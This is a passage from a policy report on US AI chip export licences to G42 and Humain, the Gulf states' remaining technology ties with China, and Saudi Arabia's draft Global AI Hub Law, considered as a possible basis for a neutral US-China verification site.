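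*AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) listed two American sites for G42 in May 2025, one of 10 MW in Texas and one of 70 MW in New York State. Together they came to less than a tenth of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, so G42 would have needed far more American capacity to do the matching on its own. The UAE Embassy has since reported that the country is well ahead of its first-year investment targets. Those targets are part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion pledge that also covers energy, aviation and healthcare, so progress against them does not show how far the data centres match.

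### The November approvals and the first delivery

The United States issued some licences under the framework before approving any for G42's own purchases. TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that BIS had allowed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE after the country committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in America. If that is right, Washington was already using licences to make sure the UAE invested as promised.

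The US Department of Commerce approved chip sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is 35% of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 was reportedly going to receive, and nearly twice the 18,000 GB300s that Humain had planned for its first purchase from Nvidia.

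Another six months passed before any delivery became public. On 8 May 2026 Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, announced that a first batch of chips had reached the UAE and more were on the way, as reported in Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). He did not say how many chips were in it, and the reported quota was supposed to start in 2025.

### The security conditions one by one

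No full text of the security conditions appears to be public. Chavez, writing a month before the November approvals, expected the licences to ban Chinese-origin technology and personnel, and to require logs, audits and American inspection rights. Officials and G42 have described the conditions only in general terms. On those descriptions, they affect China as follows:

| Condition | Chinese users | Chinese equipment | Chinese inspectors | Public text |
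|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated Technology Environment | Not stated | Not stated | No role for them | Short descriptions only |
| Customer screening | Excludes direct tenants unless approved; indirect rental unclear | Does not exclude it | Does not address them | Brief mention in a press release |
| Physical custody | Does not stop remote use | Does not exclude it | Probably limits their entry | None |
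| Reporting | Does not exclude them | Does not exclude it | No known right to the reports | None |
| American operation | Depends on the operator | Probably excludes Chinese AI chips | Operator could refuse them | Official statements, no contracts |

The Regulated Technology Environment is the set of security rules for Emirati organisations that buy controlled American technology. Al Otaiba (2025) said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that it involves physical and cyber security, regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. In a press release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 claims to have pioneered the framework and says that it has approval under BIS guidelines. G42 therefore seems to have helped write the rules it is inspected under. The third parties are the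 closest the arrangement has to a neutral inspector, but neither Al Otaiba nor G42 named them or explained who chooses them.

Customer screening is meant to keep out users Washington does not trust. The Commerce Department announced that the two governments would strengthen checks on customers' identities, and that the campus's computing power was for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. This does not necessarily keep Chinese companies out, because they can be customers of American clouds. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. In May 2025, Hawkins and colleagues found it unclear whether the administration would stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in the UAE.

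Screening can also fail when a customer lies. Patel and colleagues give the example of Sophgo, which they describe as a shell company. Through it, Huawei got the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make most of the processor dies for its Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues recommend strict checks on anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, but a Chinese front company could try to stay below that threshold by splitting its orders.

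Physical custody means making sure the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Sacks thought this was easy, since an inspector could "count the server racks to make sure the chips are still there". Patel and colleagues consider software that reports a chip's location less reliable, because someone with physical access to the chip can make it report a false location. They favour unannounced visits. Counting would probably reveal a large theft of chips, but not remote use.

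The November approvals come with reporting requirements. The Commerce Department described these as "rigorous", but said that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, so it may have announced the approvals before settling the details. Even if the companies comply fully, American officials might not learn very much. Chavez warns that verified end-user status, which no Gulf company appeared to hold when he wrote, does not necessarily show how an operator allocates its chips or trains its models. The United States also has no central body that monitors these things across foreign sites. Supervised compute would require both the United States and China to have this kind of information, and on Chavez's account even the United States may not get it.

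The plan for American companies to operate the data centres applies mainly to the UAE. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said they would run the centres there and offer cloud services across the region. Chavez describes a more divided arrangement at Stargate UAE, where G42 owns and runs the buildings while companies such as OpenAI and Oracle run the AI systems inside them. A joint inspection would need cooperation from both G42 and the American company, since G42 could let inspectors into the building but the American company would probably hold the records of what the chips had been doing. Chavez also found no equivalent at Stargate to Microsoft's agreement with G42, which provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London.

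The expected ban on Chinese personnel may matter most for a verification site, but its effect depends on wording that has not been published. If the ban covers only employees and contractors, a Chinese official could perhaps visit under escort. If it covers anyone who enters the building or handles the equipment, Washington would have to change the licence before one could inspect the site.

### How much computing power the host could offer

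Under the reported split, American companies would operate 80 of every 100 chips and G42 would operate the other 20. So the UAE could offer at most 20 for a neutral purpose, and probably fewer, because G42 rents chips to other companies. If the licences ban Chinese personnel in the broad sense, G42 could not open any of its chips to Chinese inspectors without American permission.

A shortage of chips would probably not prevent a small verification site. Setting aside 1% of G42's November allowance would provide 350 GB300s. Whether that is enough depends on the design, but G42 could spare them without much harm to its business. Supervised compute on a commercial scale would be harder to supply because it would compete with paying customers for G42's fifth of the chips.

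Nobody has reported a similar split for Saudi Arabia. Humain plans to own and operate its Nvidia data centres, while Amazon runs the cloud services in a separate "AI Zone" that the two companies are jointly funding. Nvidia's partnership with Humain leaves the host with the most control of the four Gulf partnerships that Chavez compares. Saudi Arabia could therefore, in principle, offer a larger share of its chips than the UAE, but Chavez expects the same licence restrictions there, including the ban on Chinese technology and personnel.

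### Arguments for and against the terms

The main argument for these terms is that they keep Chinese suppliers out. Patel and colleagues argue that the deals commit the Gulf to American hardware before Huawei can compete there, since Huawei could not yet make enough Ascend chips to export. Sacks also argued for moving quickly, writing that American companies had the best technology but were "no longer the only game in town". But if Huawei had few chips to sell, the Gulf states had no good alternative in 2025, and Washington could perhaps have insisted on stricter terms and published them.

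Emirati officials say that the terms have worked. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba told an American audience when he announced the first delivery. "We made a choice and we are doubling down on it." As an ambassador waiting for more chips, he had a strong incentive to say so. At the March 2026 working group, according to the State Department's account in The National, Emirati officials promised closer alignment with American technology "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute had interpreted the choice more narrowly in a May 2025 Reuters report carried by KSL. He expected the UAE to follow American standards in computing, cloud services and chip supply while keeping its trade with China. G42 had already made much the same distinction in its divestment.

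Critics worry most about diversion, in which chips or access to them pass to someone Washington has not approved. A source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. Representative John Moolenaar, who had objected to the Microsoft deal the year before, called for "verifiable guardrails" on the new one. Patel and colleagues consider the smuggling risk overstated because American companies, or firms closely tied to them, will run most of the machines. This is a reasonable response to concerns about smuggled hardware, but it does not address Chinese customers of American clouds.

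Chavez also warns of a slower danger he calls drift. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. Each step could comply with the rules, but the site might end up far larger than what American officials had reviewed. By then their main remedy would be to revoke licences, which is costly and would come after the damage was done. An agreement with China would face the same problem, since inspectors who had approved a site at one size would need to know when it grew.

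Dependence on American licences is the main drawback for the Gulf states. The UAE waited almost a year after the May 2025 announcement for the first public delivery, without knowing how far the United States would keep its promise. But Chavez points out that the United States also depends on the Gulf. Gulf money helps to pay for American AI companies and their data centres, and it may come to influence American export decisions. If the UAE ever wanted permission to host a joint site, that money would probably be its best bargaining tool.

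## 2023 to 2026: the Chinese technology and investments the Gulf kept

The American conditions cover advanced AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Outside those data centres, Saudi Arabia and the UAE still use Chinese telecoms equipment and cloud services, Saudi companies run Chinese AI models, and state funds in both countries still invest in China. This is hedging, which means keeping useful ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on only one. The two states hedge to different degrees, and both hedge far more in some layers of technology than in others.

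### Telecoms and cloud services

Huawei has worked on Saudi phone networks since 2002. Huawei (2023) claimed in a press release that it had supported the kingdom's 5G roll-out and connected 3.5 million people in rural areas. The evidence for the UAE is less direct. The Week lists the UAE among the Gulf countries whose telecoms networks use Chinese technology, and reported in June 2026 that existing Chinese infrastructure in the region was still operating. The BBC had reported a year earlier that the UAE had reduced its reliance on Huawei hardware. It is uncertain how much Huawei equipment remains in Emirati networks.

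Phone networks probably matter less to an AI site than its chips do. Encryption can protect data crossing a network, but whoever maintains the equipment might still see when data is moving, or interrupt it.

A cloud region is a bigger commitment because the foreign company runs the computers itself. Huawei Cloud opened one in Riyadh on 4 September 2023, with three separate zones so the service can keep running if one fails. Huawei promised 68 services, including its Pangu AI models, and planned to serve the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa from there. It had said in February 2023 it would invest $400 million over five years, according to Al-Monitor's *China’s Huawei opens cloud data center in Riyadh to grow MENA footprint* (2023). A Huawei official said the centre would support Saudi government services and Arabic language models.

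ECFR argues that the Gulf states often turned to Chinese companies because the United States hesitated to work with the Gulf on the most advanced technology, and that Chinese suppliers stepped in when Washington tightened its chip controls in late 2023. That may explain some later deals, but not Huawei's Riyadh cloud region, which the company announced months before Nvidia disclosed the first licence requirements for the Middle East.

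The region is also small compared with the American-supplied projects. At Alexander's estimate of at least $10 billion per gigawatt, $400 million would pay for at most about 40 MW. Humain now aims for 3 GW by 2030, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Huawei's announcement does not name the chips its AI services run on, so the region's value for serious AI work is hard to judge.

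Saudi officials want more of this cooperation. In January 2026 a spokesman for the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government's AI agency, called China an important partner in AI and computing. SDAIA was working to set up partnerships with Huawei on data centres and cloud computing, and with Alibaba Cloud on cloud services and AI platforms, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia considers China key partner in AI, data computing sectors* (2026). Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, has an interest in reporting such remarks, but the spokesman was on the record. His wording suggests at least some of the partnerships were still plans.

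The clearest example in the UAE is Alibaba Cloud's second data centre in Dubai. Alibaba chose to build there and sells to any customer, so the centre shows that the Emirati authorities tolerate a Chinese cloud but not that they depend on one. It is also in a different emirate from G42's Abu Dhabi campus.

### Chips and other hardware

Neither state appears to be buying Chinese AI chips for its main projects. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls" (Fortune, 2025). This gave companies that wanted Nvidia's chips a reason to avoid Huawei's.

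Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, disclosed in October 2025 that the company had gone further and guaranteed American officials it would not buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Three weeks later, Washington approved Humain's chip purchases.

Amin spoke for only one company. Three months after his interview, SDAIA described Huawei as a data centre partner, and the promise as he described it would not require Huawei to close its Riyadh cloud region. In Abu Dhabi, G42 similarly gave up its Chinese shares, but a sister company took over the fund that held them. In both countries, the assurances given by the company that buys American chips do not cover the rest of the state.

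Saudi Arabia is also bringing in Chinese manufacturing. Alat, a Saudi state company, invested $2 billion in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo through three-year, interest-free bonds that it can exchange for shares. The partners began work in February 2025 on a Riyadh factory for laptops, phones and servers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«لينوفو» تكشف في «ليب 26» عن أول حاسوب محمول تصنعه في السعودية* (2026). The factory has produced its first laptop, and Lenovo planned to start volume production in late 2026. If the American licences ban Chinese-origin technology, as Chavez expects, Humain may not be able to put its Nvidia chips in the factory's servers.

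For now, the Gulf gives up little by avoiding Chinese chips, since China cannot export enough of them. In a paper for the Middle East Institute, Soliman places Huawei's Ascend 910C only one generation behind the best American chips and expects that China might be able to supply gigawatt-scale projects abroad within a few years. He notes that Malaysia has already announced a national system that runs DeepSeek's models on Ascend servers.

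### AI models

Chinese companies have become major suppliers of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can run these models on their own computers without sending any data to the developer, and the developer cannot switch off copies already downloaded.

The best-known Gulf example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia announces $14.9bn tech investments, DeepSeek opens in Gulf* (2025) reports that DeepSeek began operating through data centres in Dammam belonging to Aramco Digital, the technology arm of the Saudi state oil company. Amin, who had previously run Aramco Digital, told the LEAP conference in Riyadh in February 2025 that data was "stored locally and never transferred elsewhere once used". Aramco Digital could have run the published models without any DeepSeek staff or equipment, and Amin's description fits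 that better than it fits the headline, which suggests that DeepSeek itself had moved in.

The chips in Dammam were probably American. Groq (2025), an American chip company, announced that it was serving customers from a data centre in Dammam and that Saudi Arabia had committed $1.5 billion to expanding the service. At the same conference, its chief executive appeared with Amin and demonstrated several models running live from Dammam, including "a reasoning LLM". If the reasoning model was DeepSeek's, a Chinese model was running on American chips in Saudi Arabia, and the Saudis were keeping the data.

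Humain has used both American and Chinese models. In August 2025 it put two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Groq chips in its own data centres, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership* (2025). On 3 September 2026 it released humain-m3, a 428-billion-parameter Arabic model built on MiniMax-M3, which the Chinese developer MiniMax had published in June. Humain trained the base model further on more than a trillion tokens (small pieces of text) of Arabic. Humain says the new model had the highest average score across seven Arabic benchmarks among the leading models it tested.

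Those details come from *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, an account of Humain's announcement in Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) also reports the Chinese base and interprets it as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. Humain may have chosen a Chinese model for the more practical reason that it wanted a big model it could modify. Global Times cites a report by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which found that in almost every month of 2026 the largest and best-performing Chinese open model was larger than any American one.

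The choice is in tension with Humain's assurances to Washington. Humain has said that it will not build on Chinese technology, which seems to include a Chinese base model, although humain-m3 does not break the narrower promise about Huawei equipment that Amin described in 2025. The choice may also be a problem under American rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance warning of the consequences of letting American AI chips train or run Chinese models, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… Humain, Tareq Amin, US chip vendors, Deutsche Telekom*. It is unclear whether Washington would still call a model Chinese after a Saudi company had trained it on a trillion more tokens.

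Aramco has bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion. EnterpriseAM reports that the agreement also covers AI, computing and digital assets. If these include Aramco's Dammam operation, Humain could take over the site where Aramco ran the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Abu Dhabi first built on a Chinese model and later replaced it. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) built from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers chose Qwen2.5-32B because it had no special training for reasoning, which made it easier to test what their own methods added. They ran the finished model on chips from Cerebras, an American company.

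In December 2025 the university published K2-V2, its own 70-billion-parameter base model. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the model as "built from scratch" and says it outperforms one large Qwen model and comes close to a newer one. The next version of K2 Think, released in January 2026, used that base, and MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the result "fully sovereign". The claim is fair in the sense that the model no longer relies on Chinese weights. The developers still drew on other people's published work, including science questions from Nemotron, an Nvidia dataset, but no foreign supplier can take back material the university already has.

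On the day Humain released its MiniMax-based model, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, according to The National's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (2026). Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the institute also published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) so researchers can reproduce the results.

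MBZUAI's published work comes closest of anything in the Gulf's AI programmes to what a suspicious government would want from a verification site, since American and Chinese experts could both examine the evidence without trusting Abu Dhabi's word. But MBZUAI can publish only its own work, and OpenAI and the other tenants of the Abu Dhabi campus have no duty to publish theirs.

The UAE's other main model family, Falcon, also seems to rely little on Chinese technology. The state-run Technology Innovation Institute built its latest Emirati Arabic model on an earlier Falcon model and runs a joint laboratory with Nvidia, according to WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026). But Raphaël Peyret, who advises Gulf founders on AI, told TechRound that these founders use whatever is cheapest and performs best, including Chinese open-weight models.

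### Capital

Emirati state money still goes to China, but public evidence of the amounts is poor. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that funds such as Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) still invest there, but she gave no amounts or company names. The ByteDance shares that passed from G42's control to Lunate's are a more specific example, although the holding is small for a sovereign fund.

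Some of this money may have reached Chinese AI developers directly. TechRound, citing research by the American Security Project, reports that Middle Eastern and North African funds made strong returns when MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, listed their shares. The report is second-hand and does not name the funds, so it does not establish whether any of them belonged to the Emirati or Saudi state.

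The Saudi evidence is stronger, but most of it is outside AI. Speaking about energy and chemicals in Beijing in March 2025, Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, said China was "among our key investment destinations" (Aramco, 2025). Aramco reaffirmed its long-term commitment to China at a Beijing business forum in June 2026 (Aramco, 2026). Alat's $2 billion for Lenovo is the largest known Saudi investment in Chinese computing among these deals, and nearly as much as Aramco paid for almost half of Humain.

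Gulf investment in American AI appears to be much larger. MGX was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Ambassador Al Otaiba claims that the UAE has already invested a trillion dollars in the United States across all sectors. Still, the Chinese investments give the funds a reason to want good relations with Beijing, and Washington has not publicly demanded that they sell them all. G42 was under pressure because it needed chips, whereas ADIA can buy Chinese shares without an export licence.

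### Research staff

There is little public evidence of how many Chinese researchers work in Gulf AI laboratories. The BBC reports that the UAE offers foreign researchers low taxes and long-term visas, but does not say how many come from China. MBZUAI's institute has a laboratory in Silicon Valley, so it may recruit some of its researchers in America.

China's contribution to training is more visible in Saudi Arabia. Huawei promised in 2023 to train 200,000 developers there over five years, and SDAIA's plans with the company include AI training. Lenovo has trained a first group of Saudi engineers at its factories abroad. People who learn on Chinese systems may prefer them later, so this training could matter more in ten years than it does now. The expected ban on Chinese personnel would still apply in the licensed data centres.

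### "We are not hedging"

Al Otaiba's claim in May 2026 that the UAE was not hedging is hard to reconcile with these ties to China. In the same speech, he called the country "all in on American tech" and denied that it was "diversifying away", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Six months earlier, ECFR had concluded that Gulf countries had "no intention of permanently cutting technological ties with China".

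ECFR supports its conclusion with Alibaba's Dubai data centre and a series of Saudi memoranda of understanding from September 2025. These included agreements with the electronics company BOE on smart displays, Kyland on industrial control systems, and Tsinghua Unigroup on semiconductors and AI in manufacturing. Such memoranda usually state an intention to cooperate without obliging anyone to spend money. The evidence is stronger for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE, and it concerns trade and factories more than advanced AI chips.

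Both claims can be true if Al Otaiba meant the chips and clouds that the UAE's main AI companies use. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, the Abu Dhabi campus depends on American partners, and the university no longer needs Qwen as a base for its models. If he meant all Emirati technology, his claim is wrong, because Alibaba has two data centres in Dubai and Chinese equipment apparently remains in the phone networks. His words do not cover investment, where the hedging continues.

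Peyret rejects the word "neutrality" for a different reason. He told TechRound that the Middle East is "deliberately partnering with everyone", comparing this to the UAE's purchase of air defences from several countries. The comparison works for models, since a company can use one from OpenAI and another from MiniMax, but not for the best AI chips, because the United States supplies them and sets conditions on the buyer's dealings with China.

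### What the two states' choices mean for a neutral site

The table compares the Chinese ties of the two states by what each would let China do.

| Layer | Saudi Arabia | UAE | What the tie could give China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Huawei, including 5G | Some Huawei equipment | Influence through maintenance and spare parts |
| Cloud | Huawei's Riyadh region | Alibaba in Dubai | Control of its own company's machines |
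| AI chips | Humain has ruled out Huawei | G42 has dropped Chinese suppliers | Very little |
| Models | DeepSeek and MiniMax | Qwen, since replaced in K2 Think | Prestige, but no control over downloaded copies |
| Capital | Lenovo, energy and chemicals | ADIA, Mubadala and Lunate | Some influence over investors |
| Staff | Huawei and Lenovo training | Little evidence | Familiarity with Chinese systems |

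Saudi Arabia hedges more openly than the UAE. Its government agency publicly courts Huawei, a Chinese cloud supports state services, and its national AI company has built its Arabic product around a Chinese model. The UAE has moved its Chinese ties away from the companies that buy American chips. Park is sceptical that Washington rewarded the UAE for this with better access. Congress has raised questions about both countries' ties to China, and she found no formal American statement that favours one over the other on those grounds.

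Qatar also has both Chinese-supplied networks and a stake in American AI. Its sovereign fund, QIA, has invested in Anthropic.

None of these ties gives Beijing a right to see what happens on American chips. When Aramco Digital runs DeepSeek's model, no Chinese official gets access to the machine or its records. When ADIA, an Emirati fund, buys Chinese shares, China gains no stake in an Emirati data centre. A neutral host would have to give both powers access to the same computers. The Gulf can remain open to Chinese models and investments without giving China that access.

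The large Gulf projects use American chips, so Washington could try to restrict which models run there. The Week overlooks this when it suggests that cheap Chinese open models could give the Gulf AI without geopolitical entanglements. Ahmad Shadid, whose organisation works on secure computing with Nvidia chips, told TechRound that the region's neutrality depends on access to American chips and would not survive new restrictions built into the hardware.

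Huawei's Riyadh cloud region complicates his point because a Chinese company does run computers there. Humain has American-supplied data centres elsewhere in the kingdom, so Saudi Arabia already hosts both powers' technology and works as an open market. To host a verification site, the Saudi government would have to let Chinese experts examine the American machines, or American experts the Chinese ones. Selling to both sides has not required either.

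## April 2025 onwards: Saudi Arabia's draft law for foreign data centres

On 14 April 2025, Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published the draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The law would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi Arabia under foreign law. It is the most ambitious attempt in the Gulf to give foreign parties a special legal status by law. Saudi Arabia can do business with both the United States and China without giving either such a status, but a joint site would need one, because officials of the two rival governments would handle sensitive records on Saudi soil and each would want protection from the host as well as from the other.

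In *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, O'Connell (2025) points out that the draft uses "AI" only in its title and refers to "advanced technologies" in the text. That wording is probably broad enough to cover a verification site, though CST wrote the draft to attract investment rather than to provide for inspections.

### The Estonian precedent

The draft builds on the idea of a data embassy, a data centre in one country where another country's law applies by agreement. Estonia pioneered the idea by signing an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, according to Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam (2025) in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies*, and Monaco signed a similar one in 2021. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, as EnterpriseAM reports.

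Estonia needed a special agreement because the main treaty on embassies, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, does not clearly protect a data centre. The Convention bars the host's officials from entering a diplomatic mission without consent. This protection covers only buildings that serve the mission's purposes, such as representing the home country or negotiating with the host, and a separate data centre does neither. A government could argue that its servers hold a mission's archives, which the Convention protects wherever they are, but a backup of a national land register is not obviously an embassy's archive. Meenagh and colleagues give this gap as the reason for the separate agreements with Luxembourg.

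A government could avoid the problem by putting the servers inside its actual embassy, an option EnterpriseAM also describes. That might suit a small backup, but it would be awkward for verification, because the other power's inspectors could enter only with the permission of the state they were checking.

Estonia's arrangement is much simpler than a joint Gulf site would be, because it has one guest, which stores its own data and doesn't have to convince anyone else that the data is genuine. Even so, Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for a host to accept sensitive work that it cannot see. The guest has a worry too, since whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it.

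### Three kinds of hub

The Saudi draft would replace one-off arrangements with a general framework for three kinds of "hub". A hub can be a whole data centre or an isolated, clearly marked part of one. The main differences, which CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) and the other law firms' accounts describe, are as follows:

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
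| Who runs it | The guest country | A private operator | An approved provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whom it serves | The guest country alone | The operator and its users | The provider's customers |
| Who makes the agreement | Saudi Arabia and the guest country | Saudi Arabia with the guest country, and also with the operator | The provider, with Saudi approval |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customers' data, the law of each customer's home state |
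| Immunity | Similar to an embassy's | Unclear | None |

The private hub is closest to Estonia's model. The guest country would receive "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", according to the draft text quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The agreement between the two states would determine the scope of these protections. Saudi authorities could enter only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell.

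An extended hub involves a company, the operator, as well as the two governments. The guest country must guarantee that the operator follows the relevant laws and good practice on data protection and security. The rules for private hubs apply unless the parties agree otherwise, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), but CMS finds the draft unclear on whether the operator would get the same immunities.

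In a virtual hub, foreign law would cover customers' data but not the building. Courts in a customer's home state would have exclusive jurisdiction over that customer's data. They could order the provider to disclose or preserve it, and Saudi authorities would help enforce their final orders.

Saudi Arabia would keep more power over virtual hubs than over the other two kinds. It could "take action" if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the data might harm the kingdom "or any other state". That last phrase would give Saudi officials a legal ground to intervene if Washington complained that Chinese work in a virtual hub threatened the United States.

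### How an arrangement ends

The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if the kingdom no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest country. Pinsent Masons also describes a general clause under which nothing in the law may prejudice Saudi security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. The government could use that clause to quickly override almost any protection in the draft. Stephen Beard, a property dealmaker at the consultancy Knight Frank, called the draft "optically a fantastic move" but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?", according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*.

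A guest government would therefore be safer relying on its treaty with Saudi Arabia than on the statute, because under international law a state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty. The treaty helps only if it omits the general security clause or defines it narrowly.

Accounts of the draft differ on how much time guests would have to move their data out. Pinsent Masons says the law would still apply for 120 days after termination, or longer if the notice allows it, while customers moved their data elsewhere. EnterpriseAM also reports that guest countries would have 120 days to retrieve their data. Al Tamimi & Company, which goes through the draft article by article, applies the 120 days to virtual hubs and says the privileges of private and extended hubs would last for whatever period the agreement with the guest country set. If that is right, a foreign government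 could not count on 120 days for a private or extended hub unless it had negotiated them.

### Still a draft in December 2026

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have adopted, amended or dropped the draft law by December 2026. The timeline accompanying Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation* (2025) ends with the close of the consultation on 14 May 2025. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide online in May 2026, the draft had not become law. A month later, an executive at the data-storage company NetApp described it as "currently under review" in an article distributed by AETOSWire.

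The delay would not prevent a joint site, because Saudi Arabia could negotiate a treaty for it, much as Luxembourg hosts Estonia's data under an agreement between the two states. But without the law, the parties would have to write every protection themselves, and nobody has yet tested how Saudi authorities would treat a foreign hub.

Other Gulf states have tried narrower arrangements. Since 2018, Bahraini law has let foreign states apply their own laws to particular cloud services there, with separate approval for each provider, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*. The UAE had recently made data-embassy agreements with France and Italy when Computer Weekly reported on the Saudi draft in May 2025. In January 2026 G42 was promoting its digital embassies as protection against natural disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper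 option for countries with expensive land and energy, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). The reports on these Emirati plans don't mention a right for one guest to inspect another.

### One building with two guests

If the United States and China agreed to use one building near Riyadh to check each other's claims about AI training, the draft as written would allow them to share it, since a hub can be part of a data centre. Saudi Arabia could sign an agreement with each country and create two private hubs, one under American law and one under Chinese law, with a corridor under Saudi law between them.

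This would produce two hubs that work like neighbouring embassies, each used only by its own guest and protected from both the host and the other guest. Verification needs at least one room that both guests can enter and neither controls. An extended hub would not solve this, because the law of one guest country would apply throughout. A virtual hub could serve American and Chinese customers together, but it would treat their data separately and give neither government a right to see the data of the other's customers.

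If the United States submitted records of a training run through a virtual hub, it would be both the prover and the customer, so American courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the records that China wanted to check. An American judge could order the provider to withhold them. China would have the same advantage when it was the prover. A treaty would need to put the shared room and its records under separate rules, outside the jurisdiction of both countries' courts. It could leave each government responsible for its own staff and keep everyone else in the building under Saudi law.

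The two powers could also create a joint body and have Saudi Arabia grant the immunities to that body. Austria has such an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is based in Vienna. The Saudi draft defines its guests as countries, so this too would require a separate treaty, but the two powers would not have to choose between American and Chinese law.

The draft's limits on Saudi officials would be useful to both guests. A treaty would have to add a right for each guest to enter the shared room, which the draft lacks, with rules on notice, how many people may come and who must accompany them. It should also cover emergencies in detail, because after Iran's attacks on data centres in the region, a fire at the site is a realistic possibility. Firefighters could not wait for permission from Washington and Beijing, but both governments would want to examine the equipment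 for tampering afterwards.

Someone could also interfere with the site from outside. The immunity for "communications" would forbid Saudi officials from intercepting data, but the cables outside the building would still run through Saudi territory. Amrik Sangha, a consultant with the law firm Gateley, told Computer Weekly that Saudi Arabia still had to settle the status of private point-to-point cables that would carry foreign data "without monitoring". If it refused to allow them, the guests would have to rely on encryption or carry the data in by hand.

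**Seizure.** The immunity for the "technology stack" would presumably stop Saudi authorities from confiscating a private hub's computers, but it would not stop one guest from removing equipment that the other still needed to examine. If an American company owned the chips, the US government might order it to remove them during a dispute. If Humain owned them, its creditors might have a claim. A treaty would have to bar anyone from removing or altering shared equipment without both guests' consent, whoever owned it, and let each guest keep a copy of the agreed results.

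Two separate agreements with Saudi Arabia would create no duties between the United States and China. If American staff blocked a Chinese inspector, China could complain to Saudi Arabia, but Saudi Arabia might not have broken any promise. The draft law doesn't cover such a case, so all three states would have to sign one treaty or a set of linked treaties. They might send technical disagreements to a joint commission and the rest to arbitration, although great powers accept arbitration far less readily than companies such as Microsoft and G42 do.

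Termination would also need joint terms. Under separate agreements, the Council of Ministers could, perhaps under American pressure, expel China and let the United States stay. The site would then become American, possibly with Chinese records still inside. A joint treaty could make both guests' rights end together and keep inspections going during the notice period. That period should probably be longer than 120 days, which is plenty of time to copy files, but the two powers would also have to find another host, agree on terms and equip a new building.

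### Why immunity does not free the chips

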